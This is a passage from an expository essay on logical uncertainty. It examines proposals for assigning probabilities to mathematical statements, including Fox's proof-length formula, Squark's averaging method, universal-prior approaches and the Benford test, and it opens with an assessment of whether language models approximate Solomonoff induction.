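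This is correct, but a lower bound can rise and still be far below M(x), and an ordinary file compressor also provides one. Wan and Mei also build the model's parameters into the universal computer, so the parameters add nothing to the program's length. As Sterkenburg points out, if we are free to choose the universal computer, any computable predictor counts as an approximation to M. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) report in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* that a later version of Wan and Mei's work explicitly assumes that the constructed prior is close to Solomonoff's.

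Li and Teng describe when a claim like this would hold. If the training sequences come from a range of sources, a model that perfectly minimises its prediction loss will predict like a weighted average of those sources. This gives Solomonoff's method only if the weights are close to 2^(−K(μ)). Researchers can produce such weights by generating the data with random programs, but there is no particular reason to expect them in ordinary text.

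Zenil and colleagues also tested the idea on 26 versions of language models with up to 35 billion parameters, using sequences of digits. By the dominance argument, a weighted average that gives a tenth of its weight to some simple code can never fall more than log2(10) = 3.32 bits behind that code. After 24 digits, every model had fallen further behind than this, the best by 4.5 bits and the median by 36.5. However, over 256 digits the three best settled at between 7 and 13 bits behind, as expected of an average that gave the code a smaller weight, so the test doesn't rule out that these three behave like such an average. Zenil and colleagues favour a rival approach based on explicit programs, so an independent test would be welcome. So far the evidence supports only the weak claim that a language model, like any good compressor, provides a lower bound on M.

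## Weighing a statement by the length of its proof

Solomonoff's prior gives a program less weight the longer it is. In 2014 Benjamin Fox proposed on the forum LessWrong that a true mathematical statement should similarly get a lower probability the longer its shortest proof is. He expected the system to be uncomputable, like Solomonoff's, but hoped it would still be useful as a limiting case of computable methods. He cared most about provable statements that nobody has proved yet. Priors based on models give all such statements probability 1, so they don't answer his question.

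### The formula

Fox has three requirements. A longer shortest proof should mean a lower probability. Only axioms should get probability 1, and since an axiom counts as its own one-line proof, these are the sentences with proofs of length 1. An undecidable sentence should get 1/2, because either it or its negation is true and, he argues, we could never find out which. For a true sentence φ, he proposes

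P(φ) = 1/2 + 2^(−L),

where L is the length of the shortest proof of φ. If φ has no proof, L is infinite and the last term is zero. A false sentence gets 1 minus the probability of its negation.

An axiom therefore gets 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. A theorem whose shortest proof has two lines gets 0.75, and one that needs ten lines gets 1/2 + 1/1024, or about 0.501. The negation of that ten-line theorem gets about 0.499, and an undecidable sentence gets exactly 0.5, whether it is true or false.

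Fox considered the rule for learning his most important idea. When someone proves a sentence, we add it to the axioms and recalculate all the probabilities. For example, suppose the first six lines of a theorem's ten-line proof prove a lemma. Once the lemma is an axiom, one line replaces those six, which shortens the proof to five lines and raises the theorem's probability from 0.501 to 0.531. The probability reaches 1 only when someone proves the theorem itself. A coherent reasoner can't learn from a lemma this way.

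Fox compares his rule to Solomonoff induction, in which new data eliminate the programs that don't fit. That elimination is equivalent to using Bayes' theorem, but updating under Fox's rule is not. Let ψ be a theorem with a two-line proof and φ an undecidable sentence. Then "φ and ψ" is also undecidable, so Bayes' theorem would make the probability of φ given ψ equal to 0.5/0.75, or 2/3. Under Fox's rule it stays at 1/2, because adding a theorem to the axioms can't make an undecidable sentence provable. The more sensible answer is 1/2, since ψ may have nothing to do with φ.

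But the rule also gives no weight to evidence that should count. Suppose that Goldbach's conjecture is undecidable in PA. Each even number we check gives us a theorem that it is the sum of two primes. We could add a billion of these theorems to the axioms and the conjecture would still have probability 1/2. Solomonoff's prior, by contrast, gives a high probability to a simple pattern continuing once we have observed enough of it.

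### Probabilities that do not add up

One reply to the post considers three undecidable sentences, no two of which can be true together. With the group axioms, for example, these could be "the group has one element", "the group has two elements" and "the group has more than two elements". Each sentence is true of some groups and false of others, so each gets 1/2, and the total is 3/2. The probabilities of three incompatible sentences should add up to the probability that one of them is true, which can't be more than 1. Fox accepted the point and agreed to call P a "probability assignment" rather than a measure.

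The mistake is in the argument for 1/2. It treats φ and "not φ" as equally likely because we don't know which is true, but the same reasoning would give each of the three sentences about groups 1/3. The rule also considers each sentence on its own, which ignores what we know about how undecidable sentences are related. And we can sometimes tell whether an undecidable sentence is true. Goldbach's conjecture is a Π1 sentence, so it is true if PA can't refute it. Someone who learned that it was undecidable in PA should therefore be certain of it, but the formula gives it 1/2.

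Provable sentences can also get incoherent probabilities. If φ has a short proof and ψ does not, the shortest proof of "φ or ψ" is usually a proof of φ plus one line. The extra line makes "φ or ψ" less probable than φ, although φ implies it. For example, "for every x, x + 0 = x" is an axiom of PA and gets probability 1, but "for every x, x + 0 = x, or Goldbach's conjecture is true" takes two lines to prove and gets 0.75.

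The formula also gives a bad answer for the distant digit of pi. There are ten sentences of the form "the digit is a 7", one for each possible digit. Proving the true one or refuting any of the others takes an enormous number of lines, so each gets a probability of almost exactly 1/2. Someone who bet at these odds would pay about 5 in total for ten tickets, one per digit, and get back only 1.

A different function of proof length would not help. Suppose that P gives every axiom probability 1 and obeys the addition rule P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B). If A and "A implies B" both have probability 1, then "A and not B" has probability 0, so "A and B" has probability 1, and so does B. In a standard proof system, each line of a proof is an axiom or follows from two earlier lines of the form A and "A implies B". Every line therefore has probability 1, including the theorem at the end, however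 long the proof is.

### The cost of finding a proof

Another objection in the replies is that computing a theorem's probability requires finding its proof, and by then we might as well give the theorem probability 1, since the only reason to give it less is that we don't yet know it is a theorem. Another reader doubted that anyone could estimate the length of the shortest proof without looking for that proof.

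This is right about the exact value, but a close approximation is easy to compute. Suppose we measure a proof's length in symbols. There are finitely many strings of up to 20 symbols, so a computer can check whether each one is a proof. If none of them proves or refutes φ, then P(φ) is within a millionth of 1/2. The same method works for any margin of error, so this version of the formula is *computable*, contrary to what Fox expected. This is consistent with the fact that no coherent assignment over PA is computable, because his assignment isn't coherent.

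The approximation is of little use because it is 1/2 for almost every interesting sentence. The useful information is in the tiny difference between the exact probability and 1/2. A sentence is provable if its exact probability is above 1/2 and refutable if it is below, so anyone who knew the exact value would know the answer.

Arbital's *Logical Induction (incomplete)*, an encyclopedia article, gives "everything unknown is 1/2" as an example of what a good definition of success should exclude. It discusses the number 67,867,967, which is not divisible by 2, 3 or 5. Without trying more divisors, one can still estimate the chance that it is prime from how common primes are among numbers of that size. About 1 in 18 numbers near it are prime, and ruling out those three divisors raises the chance to about 21%. Any proof that settles the question from the axioms of PA has far more than ten lines,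 so Fox's formula gives a value within 0.001 of 1/2.

### Averaging over assignments that add up

The forum writer Squark made a separate attempt in 2014 that also gives longer proofs less influence. It began with *Overcoming the Loebian obstacle using evidence logic*, whose title refers to Löb's theorem, a limit on what a formal system can prove about the reliability of its own proofs. The post starts from another forum writer's method for inconsistent axioms, which prove both a sentence s and its negation. Write each proof as a string of bits, using a code in which no proof begins with a shorter one, and toss a coin to produce a random string. P(s) is the probability that the string proves s, divided by the probability that it proves either s or "not s". If s had only a 20-bit proof and "not s" had only a 22-bit proof, P(s) would be

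2^(−20)/(2^(−20) + 2^(−22)) = 4/5.

This is closer to Solomonoff's definition than Fox's formula is, because it adds up the weights of all the proofs and those weights are the probabilities of coin tosses.

Squark gets the same ratio by minimising a penalty. For a candidate probability q for s, each l-bit proof of s adds a penalty of 2^(−l) · (1 − q)², and each l-bit proof of "not s" adds 2^(−l) · q². If the proofs of s have total weight a and the proofs of "not s" have total weight b, the total penalty is lowest at q = a/(a + b). The full system also counts proofs about the probability of s as evidence, and gives s a range of probabilities when more than one value of q has the lowest penalty.

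If the axioms are consistent, however, every theorem gets probability 1, however long its proof, so there is no uncertainty about a distant digit of pi. Squark also saw no reason for the probabilities to obey the addition rule. *Logical thermodynamics*, the follow-up post, tries to fix both problems. It considers every function p that gives each sentence a number between 0 and 1, gives probability 1 to the tautologies of propositional logic (such as "φ or not φ"), and obeys the addition rule. Each p has an energy E(p), to which longer proofs contribute less. The final probability is a weighted average,

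P(φ) = ∫ p(φ) · e^(−E(p)/T) dp / ∫ e^(−E(p)/T) dp.

T is a temperature, as in the physics of gases, and controls how uncertain the reasoner is. Near T = 0, almost all the weight goes to the functions with the lowest energy. At high temperatures, the proofs have little influence. The average of the functions p obeys the addition rule because each p does.

Suppose a sentence's only proof is 10 bits long, the energy is the penalty from the earlier post, and we average over all values of q between 0 and 1. The sentence then gets a probability of about 0.5001 at temperature T = 1, 0.58 at T = 1/1024, and 0.98 when T is about a millionth. So a proof has a strong effect if its weight 2^(−l) is well above T and almost none if it is well below.

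This method could give the digit of pi a sensible probability. A fairly short proof shows that exactly one of the ten sentences about the digit is true, but it takes a very long one to show which. At a temperature T between the weights of these two proofs, the ten probabilities would add up to nearly 1 and nothing would favour any digit, so each would get about 1/10. This is compatible with the earlier argument about proof length because axioms also get probabilities slightly below 1 when T is above zero.

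However, there are infinitely many sentences, so the integrals run over infinitely many dimensions, and it isn't clear that they are well defined. Squark suspects that one can work with a finite set of sentences and take a limit as the set grows, but does not prove it. The sentences about groups suggest why this could be difficult. Near T = 0, if the set contains only those three sentences and their combinations, then one element, two elements and more than two elements are equally likely, so each gets probability 1/3. Adding the sentence "the group has exactly three elements" splits "more than two elements" into two possibilities. There are then four equally likely possibilities, so "more than two elements" gets 1/2. The probabilities depend on which sentences are in the set, so even if a limit exists, it might depend on the order in which we add them.

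Squark also does not prove that the result is coherent at T = 0 for consistent axioms. A reader objected that if the reasoner doesn't have time to write out a statement's shortest proof, the definition should not assign a probability that the reasoner cannot work out. Squark replied that at a fixed temperature and level of precision, one can ignore long proofs, and that a sentence with only very long proofs will probably get a probability close to 1/2 unless it breaks down into simpler ones.

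### Whether to start with an uncomputable theory

The forum writer Manfred objected to the whole approach. He rejected any method of assigning a logical probability that takes longer than finding the right answer by brute force, and recommended working from the bottom up. Fox replied that he had often tried bottom-up approaches and failed, and had seen others fail too. He thought even a nonconstructive top-down theory would be a starting point, since Solomonoff induction is a powerful theoretical tool despite being entirely top-down. He didn't say which attempts had failed or why, and the next person to reply asked him what they themselves had done wrong.

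Manfred's objection is clearly right if the purpose of a logical probability is to help someone who needs an answer and has limited time, because nobody would spend more time computing an estimate than computing the answer. But the objection doesn't apply to an ideal that people use only in proofs or as a benchmark, or to undecidable sentences, where a brute-force search for a proof never ends.

In *Top down and bottom up logical probabilities*, Manfred gives reasons for working from the top down. Some desirable properties require uncomputability, and it is easier to prove things about a prior with a simple overall definition. *Asymptotic logical uncertainty introduction* explains that designers give their systems some logical omniscience because it makes the systems predictable enough to prove theorems about. Manfred also notes that once resources are limited, several top-down and bottom-up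 proposals, including his own maximum-entropy method and a version of the Demski prior, rely on similar consistency checks. He warns that he picked some of these examples because he had already noticed the similarity.

He objects that designers of top-down priors can add a penalty for complexity without explaining where it comes from. He asks, for instance, what information we have that makes longer sentences less likely to be true. The same question applies to Fox's penalty. If the axioms are true of the ordinary whole numbers, so is every theorem, so a long proof is not evidence that a theorem is false. A particular reasoner is less likely to have found a long proof, but that depends on how much time the reasoner has had, which Fox's formula leaves out. *Logical thermodynamics* at least includes this limit in its definition, through the temperature.

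Fox has to assume that an ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power can guide reasoners who have little. This is plausible for Solomonoff induction, because even a predictor with unlimited computing power would be uncertain about the next toss of a coin. But an unlimited search would settle every sentence that has a proof or a refutation, leaving no uncertainty about the sentences Fox most wanted to study. His theory therefore needs a limit on what the reasoner has worked out, and the comparison with Solomonoff does not supply one.

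Fox's formula fails because it violates the addition rule, as does any other formula that makes axioms certain and theorems less certain the longer their proofs are. This doesn't rule out an uncomputable prior. The prior of Hutter and colleagues is uncomputable and obeys the addition rule, though like every coherent prior it can leave only undecidable sentences uncertain. To rule out an ideal for unproved theorems as well, a critic would have to show that every such ideal either lacks some essential property or is uninformative about reasoners with limited time. Manfred's remark about brute force doesn't show this. A defender would need a counterpart of dominance, some guarantee that the ideal does nearly as well as any method a limited reasoner could use, and Fox's proposal offers no such guarantee.

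## Predicting truth values as a sequence of bits

M already has a proven dominance property, so we might try M itself on mathematical statements before looking for a counterpart. M applies to sequences of bits, so we can number all the sentences of arithmetic, as Gödel did, and set bit n to 1 if sentence n is true and 0 if it is false. Proving or refuting some sentences tells us their bits, and M then gives a probability for each of the others.

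### The case for using M

In *Using the universal prior for logical uncertainty (retracted)*, the forum writer cousin_it (2018) proposed a way to do this. People usually use M to predict the next bit from all the earlier ones. But M assigns probabilities to whole sequences, so we can also condition it on a fact such as "bit 7 is 1" and leave the first six bits open. A program searches through all the proofs in PA, starting with the shortest. Whenever it proves sentence N, we condition M on bit N being 1, and whenever it refutes sentence N, on bit N being 0. Each update shifts the probabilities of all the other sentences.

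The probability of a provable sentence eventually reaches 1, because we set it to 1 when the search finds a proof. cousin_it expected it to come close to 1 much sooner, reasoning that M learns every computable regularity in its data. If all the sentences in some easily recognised set are provable, then after enough examples M should give a high probability to the remaining ones, however long their proofs are. It should also learn relationships between bits, such as the rule that B is provable whenever A and "A implies B" are. There is no guarantee about undecidable sentences, but cousin_it did not mind this and called many of them "basically hallucinations".

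The claim about regularities turned out to have no proof, and cousin_it retracted the post. The whole idea also faced older objections, which the post had set out to answer.

### Demski's two objections

Abram Demski considered the same use of M in 2012, as Demski explains in *Logical Prior Probability*, and gave two reasons against it.

One problem is that nothing in M's definition reflects the fact that the bits stand for sentences. If we condition M on the bits for the axioms, the programs that remain include some that print 1 for every axiom and 0 for a theorem that follows from them. Even the negation of an axiom keeps some probability of being true. A coherent assignment would give the theorem probability 1 and the negated axiom probability 0.

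The other objection is that M averages over programs that print their bits in order, but a program can list the theorems of PA only in the order in which it finds proofs. To print them in numerical order, it would have to decide what to print for each sentence before moving on to the next. If it waited for a proof or a refutation, it would never get past the first undecidable sentence.

The order problem is serious, because M gives probability zero to getting all the theorems right. *Deep Π01 Classes* (2014) cites a proof that no program fed with coin tosses has a positive probability of printing a consistent completion of PA, which is a consistent list of truth values for all sentences that makes the axioms true. Suppose, for contradiction, that some program does. Then there are some opening tosses after which the probability is above 3/4. To classify a sentence, we run the program on all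 continuations of these tosses until at least 3/4 of them have printed the sentence's bit, and take the more common value. At least 3/8 of the continuations have printed that value, and fewer than 1/4 fail to produce a consistent completion, so at least one consistent completion contains it. The value therefore can't be 0 for a theorem or 1 for a refutable sentence. This procedure would always stop and would separate the theorems of PA from the refutable sentences, but logicians have proved that no procedure can do both.

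The same argument covers sequences that are right about every provable and refutable sentence and arbitrary elsewhere. So as the proof search goes on, cousin_it's method conditions M on a growing list of facts whose joint probability falls to zero. This would be harmless if the facts came from a computable source. M's probability for a long run of coin tosses also falls to zero, but the source's own probability falls just as fast, and dominance keeps M close to the source. No computable source has a positive probability of getting all the theorems right, so dominance gives no such guarantee here, and Solomonoff's error bound doesn't apply.

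### Programs that print bits out of order

To deal with the order problem, Demski considers programs that print pairs, each consisting of a location and a bit. The pair (40, 1) sets bit 40 to 1, and a program may fill in the locations in any order. A new prior then weights these programs as M weights ordinary ones. The definition has to specify what happens if a program prints (40, 1) and later prints (40, 0). Demski gives three options:

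- Under the *earliest-pair* rule, bit 40 stays at 1 and the later pair has no effect.
- Under the *discard* rule, the program drops out of the prior altogether, including its contributions to other locations.
- Under the *latest-pair* rule, bit 40 changes to 0. If a program keeps changing its mind about a location forever, it contributes nothing to the probabilities there.

The earliest-pair prior dominates M because a program that prints bits in order is a special case of one that prints pairs. The discard prior dominates the earliest-pair prior because an earliest-pair program can run under the discard rule if we add a check that blocks any second pair for the same location. The latest-pair prior dominates the discard prior because a latest-pair program can imitate a discarded program by printing conflicting pairs for every location forever. Demski conjectures, but does not prove, that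 none of these priors is dominated by the one it dominates.

The latest-pair rule allows a program that prints 1 for every Π1 sentence and later prints 0 for any that turns out to have a counterexample. Its latest pairs are eventually right for all of these sentences. The discard rule would discard this program at the first false sentence. But no computation can approximate the latest-pair prior, so Demski doubts its value for the study of intelligence.

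Even the earliest-pair rule removes the zero probability. A program can search for proofs in PA and print (n, 1) when it proves sentence n and (n, 0) when it refutes it. If this program is k bits long, the prior gives a probability of at least 2^(−k) to all the provable and refutable sentences having the right bits. As we condition on the theorems the search finds, their joint probability keeps falling but never goes below 2^(−k), and its limit is the probability that every one of these bits is right. The ratio of this limit to the current joint probability is the conditional probability that all the remaining bits are right, and it approaches 1 as we condition on more theorems.

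However, this solves only the order problem. After any finite number of theorems, the prior still gives some probability to contradictions. Nothing makes its probabilities for an undecidable sentence and its negation sum to 1, either. Demski regards all three priors as methods for predicting sequences, and then turns to a different prior that builds logical consistency into the process of generating theories.

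### A regularity that a prior never learns

Vanessa Kosoy prompted the retraction by asking what results supported the claim about regularities. cousin_it had assumed that the probability of a hypothesis must rise to 1 if it starts out positive and all the data agree with the hypothesis. A very simple prior was then enough to show that this is false.

Suppose a prior gives probability 1/2 to each of two sources. Source A makes every even bit 0 and tosses a coin for each odd bit. Source B makes every odd bit 0 and tosses a coin for each even bit. The hypothesis "all even bits are 0" starts with probability 1/2, because it is certain under A and has probability 0 under B, where infinitely many coin tosses would all have to give 0.

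Now let every bit be 0, and count the first bit as even. Source A gave that bit probability 1 and B gave it 1/2, so the probability of A rises to

(1/2 · 1)/(1/2 · 1 + 1/2 · 1/2) = 2/3.

The next bit is odd, so the roles are reversed and the probability of A goes back to 1/2. It alternates between 1/2 and 2/3 forever, and so does the probability that all even bits are 0. The predictions don't improve either. Before each even bit, the prior gives probability 3/4 to a 0, even after a million zeros.

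The hypothesis does not gain probability because it makes no predictions about the odd bits. Source B predicts the even bits poorly but makes up for this by predicting the odd ones perfectly. By a theorem of probability theory, such failures have probability 0 under the prior itself, but a sequence of zeros is one of the exceptions.

### Whether this can happen with M

The program "print 0s forever" outputs the all-zero sequence, so M gives the whole sequence a positive probability, and the argument about the theorem-listing program applies again. After enough zeros, M assigns a probability close to 1 to all the remaining bits being 0. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026) state in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* that for any computable sequence with a k-bit description, the total error is at most k · ln 2 plus a constant.

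M also learns the pattern if we reveal only the even bits. The source that sets even bits to 0 and tosses a coin for the rest is computable, so M gives the pattern positive probability. Other hypotheses can't gain weight by predicting the odd bits better, because those bits are never revealed.

The difficult case is a sequence in which the even bits follow a pattern and the odd bits come from no computable source. In *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011) study the example in which each even bit repeats the odd bit before it. They prove that M's probability for the correct even bit converges to 1 if we rescale M so that the probabilities of 0 and 1 sum to 1. The result holds for any computable rule that, given all the bits so far, either predicts the next one or abstains, provided its predictions are always right.

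The proof compares the programs that break the rule with those that follow the sequence. Because the rule is computable, we can detect when a program breaks it and stop the program there, so that it prints just one finite string. As the sequence gets longer, the weight of such programs becomes negligible compared with the weight M gives to the sequence.

The rescaling is essential. On some sequences, programs that stop printing take up almost all of M's weight again and again, leaving little for either a 0 or a 1. If we double each bit of such a sequence, the probabilities that unscaled M gives the repeated bits do not converge to 1. Bauwens and Kuznetsov think that this failure depends on which version of M one uses.

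They also measure how quickly rescaled M learns a pattern. If a k-bit program describes the pattern, the squared errors on the patterned bits add up to at most a constant times k^4 · 4^k. For k = 10 this is about 10 billion, ignoring the constant, compared with about 7 for a fully computable sequence. They don't know whether the exponential growth in k is necessary. For some patterns, the unsquared errors can add up without limit. So M may learn a pattern much more slowly than a fully computable sequence.

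These results help less with truth values than we would hope. If we number compound sentences after their parts, the bits for "not A" and "A and B" follow from earlier bits, so rescaled M would learn the truth tables. But it would have to read every bit in order, including the bits for open problems and undecidable sentences. Kosoy pointed out that the theorem also concerns only the later of two related bits. If a pattern makes bits i and j equal, M will predict j correctly once it has read i and all the other bits before j. A prior over mathematical statements should give the two bits the same probability while both are unknown, but no theorem shows that M does this. cousin_it doubted that the oscillation could occur with M and a computable hypothesis, but could not rule it out.

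We can avoid the numerical order by writing the questions into the sequence. In one example from Lattimore and colleagues, the sequence lists programs, each followed by the first bit it outputs. If every program on the list outputs a bit, rescaled M eventually predicts these bits correctly. Each program could search for a proof or refutation of a given sentence, so M would learn to predict the truth value of each provable or refutable sentence before it appears in the sequence. However, this only shows that M can match a proof search with unlimited time. Bauwens and Kuznetsov give a much better error bound for questions of this form, polynomial in k, but it requires a computable limit on how long each answer takes to compute, and a search through all proofs has no such limit.

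Scott Garrabrant, in the same discussion, objected that these successes depend on which hypotheses M contains, not on how M combines them. Suppose that the even bits are all 1 and the odd bits are uncomputable, and that we add to M a hypothesis that predicts the odd bits correctly. Each odd bit doubles its weight relative to a hypothesis that gives both values probability 1/2. If it then gives a 90% chance to the next even bit being 0, its relative weight falls by a factor of 10 when the bit turns out to be 1. Four odd bits are enough to make up for this loss, since 2^4 = 16, so the hypothesis can repeat this mistake forever without losing influence.

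cousin_it replied that this would be a complaint against Bayesian reasoning in general, and gave a construction that works for any prior. Garrabrant agreed, but limited the complaint to cases where the prior gives the real world probability 0. Mathematics is such a case for M, since M gives probability 0 to being right about all the theorems.

### Adding a time limit

Even if M learned every regularity in the theorems, it might do so in a useless way. Wei Dai described a short program that searches all PA proofs up to 10^100 symbols long, then prints 1 for each sentence it proves, 0 for each one it refutes, and a random bit for the rest. This program agrees with every fact that a real proof search will ever supply. Few other programs are as short and do as well, so conditioning M on these facts leaves mostly variations of this program with different limits on proof length. The probability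 M assigns to an unproved sentence would then depend largely on the result of an enormous search.

cousin_it suggested replacing M with a prior that rewards fast programs. Charlie Steiner, who had earlier written as Manfred, replied that if speed is all that counts, the winner is a table of stored answers. The table is fast, but its length grows in proportion to the number of sentences and it has nothing to say about new ones. A prior therefore has to balance length against time. The *speed prior*, for example, adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program.

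Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues had already been working on a version of the problem with a strict time limit. In *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (2015), they number the sentences of set theory and require an algorithm to give sentence N a probability within a time that depends on N. They propose the *Benford test* as a minimum standard for such algorithms.

The test uses some very large powers of 3. One arrow means exponentiation, so 3↑k = 3^k. Two arrows mean repeated exponentiation, so 3↑↑3 = 3^(3^3) = 3^27 = 7,625,597,484,987. With three arrows, 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of 3s more than 7 trillion levels high, and probably no one will ever know its first digit. Sentence n of the test is "the first digit of 3↑ⁿ3 is a 1", where ↑ⁿ stands for n arrows.

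Benford's law says that in many collections of numbers the first digit is d with frequency log10(1 + 1/d). The powers of 3 provably obey it, so 30.1% of them begin with a 1. Someone who has to answer quickly should therefore give each sentence a probability of about 0.301. An algorithm passes the Benford test if, within its time limit, it gives these sentences probabilities that converge to log10(2) ≈ 0.30103 as n grows. In *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) acknowledge that no one has proved that this sequence of towers obeys Benford's law, but note that any other sequence that obeys the law and grows fast enough would also work.

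A prior based on models doesn't help here, because each of these sentences is provable or refutable and so has probability 1 or 0. M would favour the program that computes the digits, but that program takes far too long to run.

### A predictor based on Solomonoff's

One post in the series *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* describes an attempt to pass the test by adding a time limit to Solomonoff induction. The input is a program E that slowly prints the correct bits, for example by searching for proofs. To predict bit N, the predictor does the following:

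1. It runs E for a limited time and gets the first n bits, where n is much smaller than N.
2. It draws a random program, which may itself toss coins, with longer programs less likely.
3. It runs this program within a time limit and checks whether it gets all n bits right. If not, it draws another one.
4. It outputs the program's answer for bit N.

There was a good argument that this method should work. If a program outputs "true" with the wrong frequency on the Benford sentences, we can change it to output "true" 30.1% of the time on those sentences and leave the rest of its behavior the same. The changed program is slightly longer, which reduces its weight by a fixed factor. But it has a better chance of getting each group of Benford sentences right, and this advantage grows without limit as the number of sentences increases.

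However, the selection favours programs that get all the bits right together, and this can distort their answers to individual questions. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* gives a concrete case. Let f(n) be a bit that takes 2^n steps to compute and that looks, to any faster program, like a coin that comes up 1 with probability 1/3. For large enough k, define E by

E(2k) = f(2k), and
E(2k + 1) = f(2k + 1) XOR f(10^k),

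where XOR gives 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they are the same. Predictors get k^2 steps for bit k. An even bit should therefore get probability 1/3. An odd bit should get 2 · (1/3) · (2/3) = 4/9, the chance that two such coins differ.

The case k = 3, which links bits 7 and 1,000, shows what goes wrong. Bit 7 is f(7) XOR f(1000), and bit 1,000 is f(1000). A program has 49 steps to output bit 7, which isn't enough to compute f(7), so it outputs 1 with probability 4/9. For bit 1,000 it has a million steps, and it can compute f(7) in 128 of them. If f(7) = 0, the two bits must be equal, so a program that gives different answers for them is certain to have made a mistake. Its best chance of avoiding one is to repeat its answer for bit 7. If f(7) = 1, the two bits must differ, and its best chance is to reverse that answer.

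The surviving programs therefore output 1 for bit 1,000 with probability 4/9 or 5/9, though there is no new evidence about f(1000) and the correct probability is still 1/3. A program that uses the correct probability is at a disadvantage, because its answer for bit 1,000 may contradict its answer for bit 7, even if that answer was right. Its chance of getting both bits right is lower than with copying or reversing, by a factor of 3 if f(1000) is 1 and 3/2 if it is 0. This recurs for every k, so the program's weight goes to zero.

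The same thing can happen with Benford sentences. Before any computation, the sentence "3↑ⁿ3 begins with a 1 if and only if a certain much larger number in the sequence does" should get probability 0.301² + 0.699², or about 0.579. A program that has answered it, and later finds the first digit of the smaller number, will reuse its answer for the larger number, giving it a probability of 0.579 or 0.421 of beginning with a 1 instead of 0.301.

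In the discussion under the post, Garrabrant concedes that he has no formal proof that the predictor fails on the full list of mathematical sentences. The argument works when E prints only a suitable selection of them. But nothing in the algorithm depends on E, so there is little reason to expect the predictor to do better on the full list. Garrabrant believes one could extend the argument to every method that scores programs by how many answers they get right and samples them by score and complexity.

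A person in this position would revise the estimate for bit 7, but the program has already output its answer. Garrabrant later proposed a version that combines conditional probabilities only if they were computed with the same resources. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* explains that this removes the need to stay consistent with a "past dumber self". He did not know how well this version would work. *Bounded Solomonoff Induction*, the first post in a further series, still leaves open which version of Solomonoff induction is correct for limited resources.

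### Irreducible patterns

An algorithm could pass the Benford test by having the number 0.30103 written into it. To rule this out, Garrabrant and colleagues generalise the test to every set of sentences that looks like a series of tosses of a biased coin. They call such a set an *irreducible pattern* with probability p. Every sentence in it must be provable or refutable, and a program must be able to recognise its members within the time limit T(N). No fast program should be able to pick out a subset in which the frequency of true sentences stays away from p.

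To make this precise, let W be a program of k(W) bits that selects sentences from the set within the time limit. Let r(m, W) be the proportion of the first m selected sentences that are provable. There must be a constant c such that, for every W and every m from 3 up to the number of sentences selected,

|r(m, W) − p| < c · k(W) · √(log log m) / √m.

With c = 1 and a 10-bit program, the frequency may differ from p by up to 0.15 after 10,000 sentences, but by only 0.016 after a million. The allowed difference is larger for longer programs because there are so many of them that some will select an unusual subset by chance.

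The form of the bound comes from the law of the iterated logarithm, which describes how far the frequency of heads in a series of coin tosses strays from its expected value. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if coin tosses decided the truth values, the set would be an irreducible pattern with probability 1. The law is enough to prove this for a single program. To extend the proof to all programs, they show that the chance of exceeding the bound falls faster with program length than the number of programs rises. They assume that the Benford sentences form an irreducible pattern. This assumption is much stronger than Benford's law, because it also implies that no fast program can predict any of the digits better.

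An algorithm passes the *generalised Benford test* if, on every irreducible pattern, its probabilities converge to that pattern's p.

### A learner that passes

Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that passes this test by looking for a good reference class. If 25% of the questions in some class have turned out true, and no quick way of dividing the class does better, then 0.25 is a sensible probability for the next one. The algorithm considers each candidate probability P = 0, 1/N, 2/N and so on up to 1. It also considers pairs of short, fast programs X and Y that both accept sentence N. X stands for a proposed reference class, and Y for a way of picking out part of it. Let Q be the number of sentences accepted by both that the algorithm has had time to settle (it counts them in order and stops at the first one it can't settle), and let F be the fraction of these that are true. With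 K for length in bits, the pair's score against P is

the larger of K(X) and |F − P| · √Q / (K(Y) · √(log log Q)).

A low score means that the reference class is simple and the frequency is close to P, even in the part that Y picks out. For each P and Y, the algorithm finds the X with the lowest score. For each P, it then takes the highest of these scores over all Y, and it outputs the P for which this highest score is lowest.

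Suppose that sentence N belongs to an irreducible pattern with probability p. If P is close to p, we can choose the pattern as X. By the definition of an irreducible pattern, no Y can then push the score above some constant C, however large N is. If P instead stays a fixed distance from p, we can choose the pattern as Y. Any X longer than C bits then gives a score above C. Only finitely many other programs X remain, and for each of them the frequency within the pattern approaches p as more sentences are settled. The difference between this frequency and P remains while √Q grows, so the score eventually exceeds C. For large enough N, only values of P close to p can therefore minimize the score.

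The learner avoids the problem with the Solomonoff-based predictor because it compares P with the record of each class separately. A program's good predictions on other questions can't make up for a wrong frequency on one class, and the algorithm's later guesses don't have to agree with its earlier ones. The algorithm is computable, but with a running time of order T(N) · N^4 · log T(N), it is far too slow for practical use.

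It does much less well on the properties that the top-down approach starts from. If a sentence is provable, the probabilities of its repeated double negations ("not not A", "not not not not A" and so on) converge to 1, and if it is refutable they converge to 0. Garrabrant and colleagues could not say whether they converge for an undecidable sentence. They say the method's main drawback is that it is not designed to satisfy the probability axioms in the limit. They left open whether one algorithm could both pass the generalised test and approach a coherent assignment. Logical inductors, which came soon afterwards, learn frequencies of this kind and have coherent limits.

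## Priors defined by the properties they must have

The algorithm that passes the generalised Benford test learns frequencies, but its probabilities are not guaranteed to obey the probability axioms. In the top-down approach, researchers start from those axioms and add conditions that let a prior learn general laws from examples.

### From Carnap to higher-order logic

*Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness* (Gaifman and Snir, 1982) credits Rudolf Carnap with the first programme for putting probabilities on the sentences of a formal language. Carnap's languages had names for individuals and a few properties such as "is red", but no words for "all" or "some". He also required the probabilities to stay the same when individuals swap names. In 1964 Haim Gaifman removed both restrictions by allowing any coherent assignment of probabilities to the sentences of a full first-order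 language, which can express "all" and "some". Two years later Dana Scott and Peter Krauss extended his work to a logic with infinitely long sentences.

Howson (2009), in *Can logic be combined with probability?*, describes the result of this work as a model theory for probability, in which consistency and consequence are defined much as they are for ordinary sentences. A set of probabilities is consistent if some measure on models produces them, just as a set of sentences is consistent if they are all true in some model.

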